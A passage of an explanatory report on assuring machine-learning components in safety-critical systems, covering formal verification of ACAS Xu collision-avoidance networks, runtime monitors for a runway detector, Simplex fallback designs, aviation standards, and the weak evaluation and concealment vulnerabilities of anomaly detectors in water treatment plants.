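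The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total. The 35 failures in the second row were harmless, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The fault lay in the human-written property. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement between the network and the original table. It had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

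Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

Here ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change in any one of the input numbers. A proof of this property rules out every evasion attack of size δ or less at that input. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to test one network at five inputs, with values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. At three inputs, they proved the network robust for δ up to 0.1. At each of the other two, they found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice, but proved that no change of 0.025 or less could. Proofs for larger δ took much longer. At one input, the proof took six seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1.

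A proof at five inputs does not cover the rest of the input space. Katz and colleagues defined a global version, which compares two copies of the network over all inputs, but could prove it only for small networks. Reluplex also calculates with rounded numbers. It checks that the accumulated rounding error stays small, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not strictly guarantee a correct result.

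### Why the aircraft could still collide

The proved property that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead guarantees a turn, but the turn could be too late or in the wrong direction. The property also covers only one answer. In flight, the aircraft turns, its position relative to the intruder changes, and a second later the system may use a different network. Engineers call a property of a single answer open-loop and a property of the whole repeating cycle, such as avoiding a collision, closed-loop.

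Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to determine by proof whether the system was safe under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every instruction instantly and exactly. If the system was unsafe under these assumptions, it could hardly be safe with noisy sensors and a manoeuvring intruder.

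The researchers worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance and no vertical separation. They divided all such situations into 1,267,200 cells by position, speed, heading, previous advice and whether the altitude gap had been closing. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, ran the networks to see whether they would have given the advice that led there, and repeated this second by second. If they could trace the aircraft back to more than 60,760 feet apart, the limit of the system's range, they had found a route from a harmless start to a collision. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and angles before feeding them to the networks, then replayed each suspicious encounter without rounding.

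The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near miss, as the intruder's relative direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network's input jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. Engineers could test this by encoding the direction as a sine and cosine, which do not jump, then retraining the network and repeating the encounter.

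Random simulation would rarely have found these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 for aircraft whose altitude gap was closing. The same-altitude batches averaged 17 collisions each, and the closing-gap batches averaged 0.07. When the gap was closing, the threatened aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet a second in any collision found by random simulation, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet a second.

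The usual measure of a collision-avoidance system also hides such cases. Evaluators compare the number of near collisions with and without the system, so a system can score well even if it causes some collisions itself. Waymo's injury rate was similarly a poor guide to how its cars handled closed lanes.

Bak and Tran did prove safety under narrower conditions. They showed that, under their assumptions, no collision was possible when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. That proof took 32 minutes. A second proof took about a minute and showed the same for fixed speeds of 200 feet a second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Both proofs apply only if the system also rounds its inputs in flight. Bak and Tran suggest that certifiers might favour this rounding because it makes the network behave like a large lookup table. The networks they analysed were an early prototype,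 so their findings do not show that any aircraft in service is unsafe.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a proof about a model gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system. For ACAS Xu, that connection needed a model of how aircraft move, limits on what the intruder aircraft may do and a definition of a collision, none of which is in the network.

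### How far verifiers scale

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, and an annual competition tracks their progress. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The time limits for a set of problems can total at most six hours. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate bounds and splits cases when the bounds are too loose, much as in the tiny network above.

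The ACAS Xu networks are still among the test problems, alongside image classifiers. Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification "an open problem". In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off between handling large networks and being sure of reaching an answer. They tested their verifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images.

Rounding also still causes problems. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only approximately, so judges could count both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets the constraints exactly when the organisers run the network themselves.

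The main obstacle to verifying networks that use cameras is specifying what they should recognize, and faster tools would not remove it. An engineer can describe "an intruder straight ahead" with a few limits on distance and angle, but a runway, like the person in the factory, has no definition in pixels. A verifier can show that small changes to one image leave the network's answer the same, but that result does not cover the different images from the next approach. Zheng and colleagues see severe problems of both scale and specification in verifying the large general-purpose models that designers now want to put into vehicles and drones.

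### Three kinds of monitor for a landing camera

If nobody can prove that a network will handle every image well, a monitor can try to reject the images the network will handle badly. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared monitors for a network that finds the runway in an image so that the aircraft can work out its position. They trained a small, widely used object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and validated it on images of five other runways. Images of the same runway are so alike that including some in both sets would have made the detector look better than it was.

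An operating-domain monitor checks whether the system is in the conditions it was designed for, which engineers in aviation and driving call the operational design domain. Dario and colleagues' monitor uses position and attitude readings from other sensors. It accepts an image only if the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, no more than 4 degrees to either side, and within limits for roll, pitch and yaw. Engineers can verify this monitor because its rules are explicit. However, the domain also required clear daylight, which the monitor could not check because the dataset had no weather records. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in the supplied training data fell within the limits on position and attitude, and Dario and colleagues discarded the rest.

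An out-of-distribution monitor checks for inputs unlike the training data. This one measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). It rejected an image if any of the four values was more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

An out-of-model-scope monitor checks how the network processes an input. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in a late layer of the network whenever it made a correct detection during training. They grouped these records and noted the range of each value within each group. In use, the monitor rejects a detection unless its values fit the ranges of at least one group.

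Researchers have published many other scores for unfamiliar inputs. The simplest takes the probability that the network assigns to its own answer and rejects low values, but networks are often confident when they are wrong. Another measures how far the network's internal values z lie from their training average μ, allowing for their usual spread Σ:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Most publications call both of them out-of-distribution scores. Dario and colleagues place them in the model-scope class, because a high value can mean either an unusual image or a network that has trouble with an ordinary one. An engineer diagnosing the alarm needs to know which of the two caused it.

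SafeML is a family of statistical tests that compare whole distributions of values. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses it to monitor a network that reads road signs for a convoy of automated vehicles. The method works in three steps.

1. For each colour channel, the test calculates the Wasserstein distance between the new picture and the training data. This is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the training values were 1, 2 and 3 and the new ones 2, 3 and 4, the distance would be 1.
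2. The test draws many random samples and calculates the same distance for each. The p-value is the share of samples whose distance is at least as large as the new picture's.
3. If the p-value for any of the three channels is 0.01 or less, the system treats the sign reading as unreliable and falls back to ordinary adaptive cruise control.

If the p-values are accurate, a threshold of 0.01 on each of three channels would reject up to 3% of normal pictures. At ten pictures a second, that is about one false alarm every three seconds.

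All these tests are indirect. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, explains that the correct answers are often unavailable while a system is in use, so operators watch for changes in the data instead. But a network can fail on a familiar picture or handle an unfamiliar one correctly.

### What the monitors caught and what they cost

Dario and colleagues tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that didn't overlap it closely enough to meet a strict standard. For each monitor, they then measured three shares of all images: errors it rejected (safety gain), errors it let through (residual hazard) and correct results it rejected (availability cost).

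| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors let through | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they also needlessly rejected nearly a third of all images. They rejected 41% of the images in total, and rejecting the same share at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The error rate was 20.2% across all images and still 17.7% among those that passed.

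Most of that small advantage came from the model-scope monitor, which rejected 11% of images and caught 20% of errors. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected 19% and also caught 20%, so on ordinary images it was hardly better than rejecting images at random.

The out-of-distribution monitor did much better on damaged images. Dario and colleagues added excess brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. Under the strongest noise, the detector failed on 82% of images, and this monitor rejected every image. The model-scope monitor caught few of these failures. But under a medium "frosted" blur, the detector failed on 39% of images, and the two monitors together caught fewer than a third of those failures.

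### Can such monitors be worth having?

These results support the main objection to runtime monitors, that they add a second fallible component. Monitors miss failures, and their false alarms disable a working system. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

An operating-domain monitor is meant to keep the system within the conditions for which engineers have evidence. Predicting errors is at most a side benefit, so part of the objection is misplaced. If nobody has tested a detector at five miles, a correct detection at that distance is no reason to trust the next one. When engineers claim in an assurance case that a system is safe "in this hall, at this speed", they need something to enforce those limits.

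Dario and colleagues also argue that rejecting many damaged images is acceptable because such images are rare. This is reasonable for a broken camera but less so for weather. In medium fog, the detector was right on 74% of images, yet the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 79% of them. The argument also doesn't apply to false alarms on undamaged images, because undamaged images make up most of a normal flight.

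The experiment judged each image separately, but a landing provides a stream of them. Rejecting one image matters little if the next arrives a fraction of a second later and passes. A system could also compare successive detections, since a runway does not jump sideways between frames. Neither of these helps if the cause of the rejection lasts for the whole approach. The monitors in this study were deliberately simple, so better ones may separate good results from bad more accurately.

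### A simple controller in reserve

Another answer to the objection is to check only whether the action the network proposes is safe, not whether the network is right. The Simplex architecture, which is unrelated to the simplex method inside Reluplex, works this way. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed it for control systems. It pairs a capable controller that nobody can verify with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor tracks the state of the machine and hands control to the simple controller before the machine becomes unsafe. The machine then stays safe however the capable controller fails, provided the monitor, the switch and the simple controller work.

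Sha and colleagues later adapted the design to obstacle detection in cars. A conventional program looks for obstacles in lidar data, without a neural network and without trying to classify them. Its designers proved that it will detect an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. Distant obstacles have to be taller. From this rule, engineers can work out the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time. If the network misses an obstacle that the program detects, the car brakes to a halt. But the program does not know where the lanes are, so it also stops the car for harmless objects in the next lane.

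Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to reduce these needless stops by letting the two sides exchange information. When the safety program rejects an action, it sends its constraints, such as the position of the missed obstacle, to the learned planner and asks for another proposal. If the new proposal passes the check, the car follows it, and otherwise the car brakes. Bansal and colleagues prove that the outcome is always safe under three conditions:

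- The check never approves an unsafe action.
- The car starts in a state from which a safe action exists, and each safe action leads to another such state.
- The car stays within the limits for which engineers verified the safety program.

Passing information from the network to the safety program is more dangerous, because a false output could disable the protection. Bansal and colleagues allow it only when the output comes from a function that neither feeds into the obstacle detector nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition, so the safety program may use the network's lane estimates to decide whether an obstacle is in the car's path. It may not use output from an earlier processing step that supplies the obstacle detector, because one fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the safety program.

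They tested the two directions separately, in simulated cars. With an undetected obstacle in the next lane, the older design completed 1 of 10 trips and the new one completed 7, without collisions. With an obstacle in the car's own lane, the network alone crashed every time, while both protected designs always stopped. In a different simulator, where the planner could respond to the constraints, it completed 29 of 39 trips.

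The guarantee is narrower than it may sound. It assumes working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane estimates. The rule about separate functions also concerns only whether one output feeds the other, and two such functions can still fail together. In the experiment, a single network produced both the lanes and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data, so glare could spoil both. For that case, Bansal and colleagues calculate the chance of a dangerous failure as

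f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁)

where f₁ is the chance that the lane fault causes a failure by itself, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the safety program. In the older design, the chance is just f₁. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but that depends on the numbers. If f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the chance rises from 10% to about 50%.

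The second condition is harder to meet for aircraft because an aircraft on approach can't stop, as a car usually can. Its fallback would be to climb away and try again or to give control to a pilot, and the designers would have to show that one of these remains possible at every point of the approach. The present design can't be used for collision avoidance because it assumes that obstacles are stationary.

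### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Certifiers of aircraft software traditionally expect developers to trace each line of code to a requirement, but a trained network has nothing comparable to trace. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), from the American standards body SAE International, sets out what a new standard would need to allow learned components in safety-critical systems in the air and on the ground.

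The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made the most public progress on assuring machine learning in aircraft. Its current guidance is a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 covers AI that assists a person, and Level 2 covers people and AI working as a team. The framework combines an analysis of the system's trustworthiness, assurance of the learned component, human factors and measures against the remaining safety risk. Developers must define the component's operating domain. According to Dario and colleagues, EASA also recommends collecting training data that represents that domain and stresses the need to detect unfamiliar inputs during use.

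EASA is now turning this guidance into formal specifications. It published its proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the consultation would last three months and that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. Reinforcement learning and generative AI are to follow. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would write the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA expects the new material to maintain the current level of safety.

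Manufacturers on both sides of the Atlantic are waiting for a joint standard from SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, on developing and assuring aircraft systems that contain machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The joint committee, which includes regulators, companies and universities, dates from 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. In slides for a US Federal Aviation Administration meeting that August, SAE International (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December and a committee meeting due on 7 December.

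Developers in the United States still work with DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. Bansal and colleagues interpret it as forbidding a safety layer from using information from an unverifiable learned component. Under that interpretation, a developer who wanted to use Synergistic Simplex in an aircraft would have to persuade the regulator to make an exception for the exchange of lane estimates, or its equivalent in flight.

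## Attack detectors in water treatment plants

In water treatment, researchers use learned components to monitor plants that conventional programs control, whereas the landing study tested monitors that check a learned component. A detector reads the plant's sensors and raises an alarm when the readings depart from normal operation, which may mean that an attacker has tampered with a pump, valve or sensor. Much of the evidence for these detectors comes from one small plant in Singapore, and it is weaker than their published scores suggest. In 2026, attackers got into hundreds of American water systems by routes that no such detector blocks.

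### A plant built to be attacked

iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, built the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) as a small working version of a real treatment plant. *SRLR* (2025), a paper on attacks against industrial controllers, describes its six stages and its 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves that act on the water). Programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers, read the sensors and operate the actuators.

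The plant first ran normally for seven days. Its operators then attacked it repeatedly and kept recording. The training set has 495,000 records, all from normal operation. The test set has 449,919 records, about 12% of which fall within attacks.

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) explain in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* that in each attack, the operators replaced the values of one or more sensors or actuators for a fixed time and let the plant respond. In one attack, the operators raised a chemical sensor's reading to a false value of 16, which caused the plant to shut down reverse osmosis, the stage that forces water through a fine membrane. Fung and colleagues count 32 attacks in the dataset, although some researchers count 41. The false values ranged from 0.06 standard deviations away from the normal average, which is nearly invisible, to 36.

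### From readings to an alarm

Few plants have data from attacks on their own systems, so engineers usually train a detector only on data from normal operation. Some detectors predict the next reading of every channel from recent readings. Others use an autoencoder, a network that compresses all the readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. Its reconstruction is less accurate when the combination of readings is unlike those in the training data.

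The predicting detectors that Fung and colleagues built work as follows.

1. The network takes in the last 50 seconds of readings from all n channels.
2. It predicts the next value x̂ⱼ of each channel j.
3. When the real value xⱼ arrives, the detector squares each difference and averages them: E = (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².
4. If E is above a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

Fung and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.95% of normal records held back from training fell below it. If the plant kept behaving the same way, E would exceed the threshold for about 43 seconds a day. Worn sensors and changes in operation would add to that.

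Averaging makes an attack on a single channel harder to detect. If one of 51 channels is three standard deviations from its prediction and the rest are exactly right, E is only 9/51, or about 0.18. In the attack on the chemical sensor, the false reading did not trigger an alarm by itself. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after other parts of the plant had reacted.

### A scoring rule that random numbers could beat

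Researchers usually rate these detectors by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For years, most evaluations of these detectors applied a correction called point adjustment before computing scores. If a detector flags any record within an attack, point adjustment counts every record of that attack as detected, because a single alarm may be enough for staff to react in time. In a worked example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the correction raises the F1 score of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

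*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022) tested point adjustment by giving each SWaT record a random score. With point adjustment, the random scores reached an F1 of 0.969, higher than the best trained detector's 0.935.

Under point adjustment, even random alarms can score well. Suppose a device raises an alarm at random in 1% of seconds. During a ten-minute attack, the chance of at least one alarm is 99.8% (1 − 0.99^600), and a single alarm is enough for point adjustment to count all 600 seconds as detected. Each false alarm still counts as only one second. If such attacks make up 12% of the data, the device gets a precision of about 93%, a recall of nearly 100% and an F1 of about 0.96.

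Without point adjustment, the result for random scores fell to 0.216, the same as for a detector that always sounds the alarm. The best trained detector got 0.81. Training had added very little, since Kim and colleagues got 0.78 to 0.79 from simple baselines that had learned nothing from the data, including a network with random settings.

*Unraveling the "Anomaly" in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2023) repeated the comparison on SWaT with a different autoencoder. It also used PA%K, a stricter rule proposed by Kim and colleagues, under which a whole attack counts as detected only if the detector flags at least K% of it.

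| Scoring rule | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Point adjustment | 0.903 | 0.920 |
| No adjustment | 0.756 | 0.454 |
| PA%K | 0.859 | 0.537 |

The trained network outscored an untrained one only under point adjustment. The untrained network probably does so well because its output carries almost no information, so its error mostly measures how far the readings are from their average. Many of the SWaT attacks push readings far enough from average to be detected this way. A plant operator could get the same protection by setting a simple limit on each reading.

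*Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (Sarfraz et al., 2024) also found that random predictions beat nearly every method under point adjustment, on SWaT and two other datasets. Newer comparisons still show little benefit from more complex models. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), an autoencoder ranked a SWaT attack record above a normal one 91.7% of the time, while principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that plants have used for decades, did so 92.1% of the time.

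The measures that replaced point adjustment have weaknesses too. One of them, affiliation-F1, gives partial credit for alarms close in time to an attack. In the same 2025 comparison, random scores got 69 on it and PCA got 61.5. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the new measures on six other benchmarks. On the largest, with 250 recordings, a single random run came close to the best real detector in at most 11% of recordings. But if a researcher kept the best of three random runs, it came that close on affiliation-F1 in a quarter of the recordings. Lyu recommends that researchers report single runs, or say how many they tried, and use measures based on precision and recall.

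### Detection at three false alarms a day

An F1 score also doesn't measure how many attacks a plant would catch at an alarm rate its staff could handle. This matters a great deal when attacks are rare, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, fixed the alarm rate first by setting each of 11 detectors to flag at most 0.1% of normal readings. With one reading every 30 seconds, that limit is about three false alarms a day.

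Blakely then took recordings of normal operation, altered them to imitate attacks and counted the altered readings that each detector flagged. One set of recordings came from a simulated chemical plant and the other from a real test loop that carries liquid sodium. He altered only the kinds of channel that water plants also have, such as flows, pressures, temperatures and valve commands. The table gives the best result from four statistical detectors and the best from two neural networks on the seven alterations he made to both sets of recordings.

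| Imitated attack | Statistical, simulator | Statistical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Small changes to settings, like an operator's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Several channels moved together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Sensors made less precise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
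| Slow drift with gaps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Old readings replayed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural networks did badly on the real plant even where they had done well on the simulator. The statistical methods mostly held up, except on the oscillating flow. The comparison somewhat favours the statistical methods, because their figure is the best of four and the networks' figure is the best of two. A network that flags 10% of altered readings may still alert staff to the attack. Since the simulator and plant recordings came from different processes, Blakely cannot say how much of the networks' drop in performance is due to simulation itself.

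No single statistical method was enough. A method for detecting sudden changes did no better than chance when an attack shifted a channel by a constant amount, because the differences between successive readings stayed the same. Methods that compare levels are suited to such shifts, so Blakely advises operators to combine detectors that measure different things.

### When the readings are false

The attacks in SWaT targeted the plant, but a careful attacker would also send the detector false readings to hide what was happening to the water. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina et al., 2019) measured the effect on WADI, a water distribution testbed also in Singapore. The detector's recall fell from 0.68 to 0.12 when the attacker knew how it worked and could falsify 4 of its 82 channels. An attacker who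 knew only the detector's general type, and controlled the sensors on a single controller, still reduced recall to 0.36. In a live trial on the testbed, the detector detected four of five manipulations, but none of them once the researchers falsified its readings.

Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested four detectors of other types and fooled three, sometimes driving recall to zero. They used crude false readings that a person looking at the data would have noticed. They conclude that the three detectors had not reliably learned the plant's physical behaviour, despite scoring well on the recorded attacks.

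The fourth detector resisted because of the properties it checked. Erba and Tippenhauer distinguish between spatial consistency, where related sensors agree with each other, and temporal consistency, where each reading follows plausibly from earlier ones. If a pump is filling a tank, for example, the flow meter and the level gauge should both show it, and the level should not jump. Several of the published detectors treat each sensor separately, so they cannot check spatial consistency.

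Spatial checks work best when the attacker cannot reach every sensor. Erba and colleagues found that, in a simulated water network, replaying old readings hid an attack completely if the attacker controlled all the channels. If the attacker controlled only some channels, replay usually caused extra alarms because the old readings disagreed with the live ones. A plant can therefore make attacks harder to hide by putting some sensors on a separate controller and network.

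Authentication would stop attackers from tampering with sensor readings in transit, because the receiving computer could verify that each reading came from the sensor and hadn't been changed. Erba and colleagues point out that it adds cost and that many industrial devices are decades old and don't support it. Authentication also wouldn't protect a plant if the attacker had taken over the computer that runs the detector.

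The training data need protection as well, since a detector trained on a week of data that includes an undiscovered attack may treat the attack as normal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compared eleven detectors after contaminating their SWaT training data. It recommends applying integrity controls to training data and considering contamination when choosing a model.

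### Finding the valve

After an alarm, staff have to find out which device is involved and whether the cause is an attack, a broken sensor or a harmless change in operation. Feature attribution is meant to help by ranking the channels, most simply by prediction error. In earlier work on SWaT, this correctly located eight of the ten attacks tested, but the researchers left out the rest of the dataset.

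Fung and colleagues tested attribution on 156 manipulations: 43 from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 they generated in a simulated chemical plant. For each attack that a detector flagged, they checked how high the manipulated channel ranked by error.

| Detector | Manipulated channel ranked first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction | 8% | 35% |
| PASAD (statistical) | 18% | 47% |
| LSTM network | 24% | 66% |
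| GRU network | 30% | 72% |
| Convolutional network | 39% | 68% |

Even with the best of these detectors, an operator who checked the top-ranked device first would have checked the wrong one in 61% of detected attacks. More elaborate attribution methods did no better at the moment of the alarm.

Timing was one reason. If the alarm came within seconds of the attack starting, most of the 50-second window still showed normal operation. If it came late, many other channels had already reacted and looked just as suspicious. Fung and colleagues repeated the test with a window that began exactly when the attack did. LEMNA, a method that fits a simple model to the detector's responses to altered inputs, then ranked the manipulated channel in the top 11% on average for the convolutional network, instead of the top 25%. In a plant with 51 channels, that is roughly sixth place instead of thirteenth.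 Nobody knows the start time during an attack, but investigators can try several windows afterwards on stored data. LEMNA did about as well on attacks that the detector had missed, so it could help when staff notice a problem by other means.

LEMNA was much worse at finding manipulated on/off actuators, such as valves, than manipulated sensors. Fung and colleagues suspect this is because the method treats "on" and "off" as points on a continuous scale. They got better results by averaging the prediction error with scores from two attribution methods, and giving those scores more weight for actuators.

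They also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate how useful imperfect rankings would be, on a scale from 1 to 5. A list of two channels that omitted the right one 40% of the time got 2.0, and a list of 20 that omitted it 10% of the time got 3.1. These error rates were close to what the averaged method achieved on SWaT. A list of five with a 10% error rate, better than the method could do, got 4.1. Seven people are too few for firm conclusions. Several of them complained about false alarms and alerts without context, which a longer list would only partly address.

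*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) argues that methods such as LEMNA fail in water systems because they score each channel separately. It proposes a model that also scores interactions between sensors and actuators, so it can trace odd behaviour in a pump to a different device.

### Checks based on physics

A physics-based check starts from an equation instead of a week of recordings. In a tank with straight walls and base area A, an inflow q_in and an outflow q_out should change the water level over a time Δt by

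Δh = (q_in − q_out) Δt / A

If 3 cubic metres of water an hour flow into a tank with a base of 2 square metres and 1 flows out, the level should rise by a metre an hour. If the gauge shows no rise, either one of the three instruments is wrong or the tank is leaking. Such a mismatch is much easier to diagnose than a network's average error over 51 channels, and Fung and colleagues expect operators of physics-based detectors to need attribution less.

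But physics-based detectors require someone who understands the process well enough to write the equations, which is easy for a tank and harder for a chemical reaction or a membrane that slowly clogs. They aren't necessarily secure either. The tank equation still balances if an attacker falsifies all three readings consistently, and Erba and Tippenhauer note that researchers had already found many of these detectors vulnerable.

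Engineers can combine the two approaches in several ways. The most direct is to calculate how far each equation is from balancing and feed the results to a learned detector along with the raw readings. The detector then doesn't have to discover the tank equation, and it can still learn patterns that nobody has written down. Engineers can also restrict what the network can learn. In KIT's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, a joint project with Carnegie Mellon University, the network learns relationships only between physically connected parts of the plant. KIT reports that the network detects attacks about as well as leading detectors, with fewer parameters, and that its structure supports attribution. *SRLR* goes furthest towards written rules by using the recorded data to recover the controllers' logic as formulas.

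Some researchers have added language models to detectors. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) pairs one with a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the plant, to explain alarms. Its test covered four attack scenarios and only part of the SWaT data, and did not include a comparison with the best neural detectors. A language model without a digital twin did badly in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026), from RWTH Aachen University. According to Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*, the model ran out of memory on a 96 GB machine when it monitored all of SWaT, and raised alarms almost constantly when it monitored one part of the plant at a time.

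### The break-ins of 2026

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed American water and wastewater systems in July 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA: Over 100 Internet-Exposed Water Systems Targeted in July Cyberattacks*). In many cases, the plant's controllers were connected directly to cellular modems (Slashdot, 2026, *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks*). Some of the attacks reportedly disrupted operations (Abdullahi, 2026, *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*). Suspicion had fallen on groups linked to Iran, though CISA had not publicly blamed anyone by late August (Jones, 2026, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems*).

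According to *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026), the campaign had hit hundreds of systems in at least 12 states by October. Many of the devices should never have been online, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with unrelated equipment. In December, *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that the same hackers had hit thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries.

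A learned detector would not have kept these attackers out, because it detects the effects of an attack on the plant. It might have alerted staff to a crude manipulation, but an alarm helps only if someone can respond in time. If a detector detects a share r of harmful attacks (its recall) and staff prevent the harm in a share s of those, the share that still do harm is 1 − rs. When s is 0.5, raising recall from 0.6 to 0.8 reduces that share from 70% to 60%. At a small utility with nobody on duty at night, s could be close to zero, so a better detector would make almost no difference. Disconnecting the modem blocks every attack that depends on it, whether or not anyone is at work.

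Weak security also undermines the detector. An intruder who has taken over a plant's controllers can falsify the readings they send. The intruder may also reach the detector's computer if the network has no internal barriers. The results from WADI show that the detector may then retain little recall. A detector that requires a new connection to the plant can give attackers another way in.

Some plants cannot fix basic security weaknesses quickly, which is the best argument for buying a detector anyway. An old controller without authentication will stay vulnerable until someone replaces it. But a utility can usually put it on a separate, protected network, which also makes a detector's readings more trustworthy. After that, a detector can add protection against threats that passwords don't stop, such as an employee who misuses legitimate access, and it may also catch failing equipment.

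The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, which wants binding rules for the control systems in federal buildings, has similar priorities. Its policy director, Michael Garcia, told Greig that agencies should start with the basics that mattered most in recent incidents, such as changing default passwords and dividing up networks. The binding rules would not apply to water utilities, but Jones reported growing support for overseeing utilities more strictly and giving them more money.

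## Forecasting and measurement in electricity grids

Electricity grids can store little of the power they carry, so operators must match generation to consumption from moment to moment. They schedule generation from demand forecasts and work out the grid's current condition from many meter readings. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes uses of machine learning in forecasting and in decision support for control-room staff.

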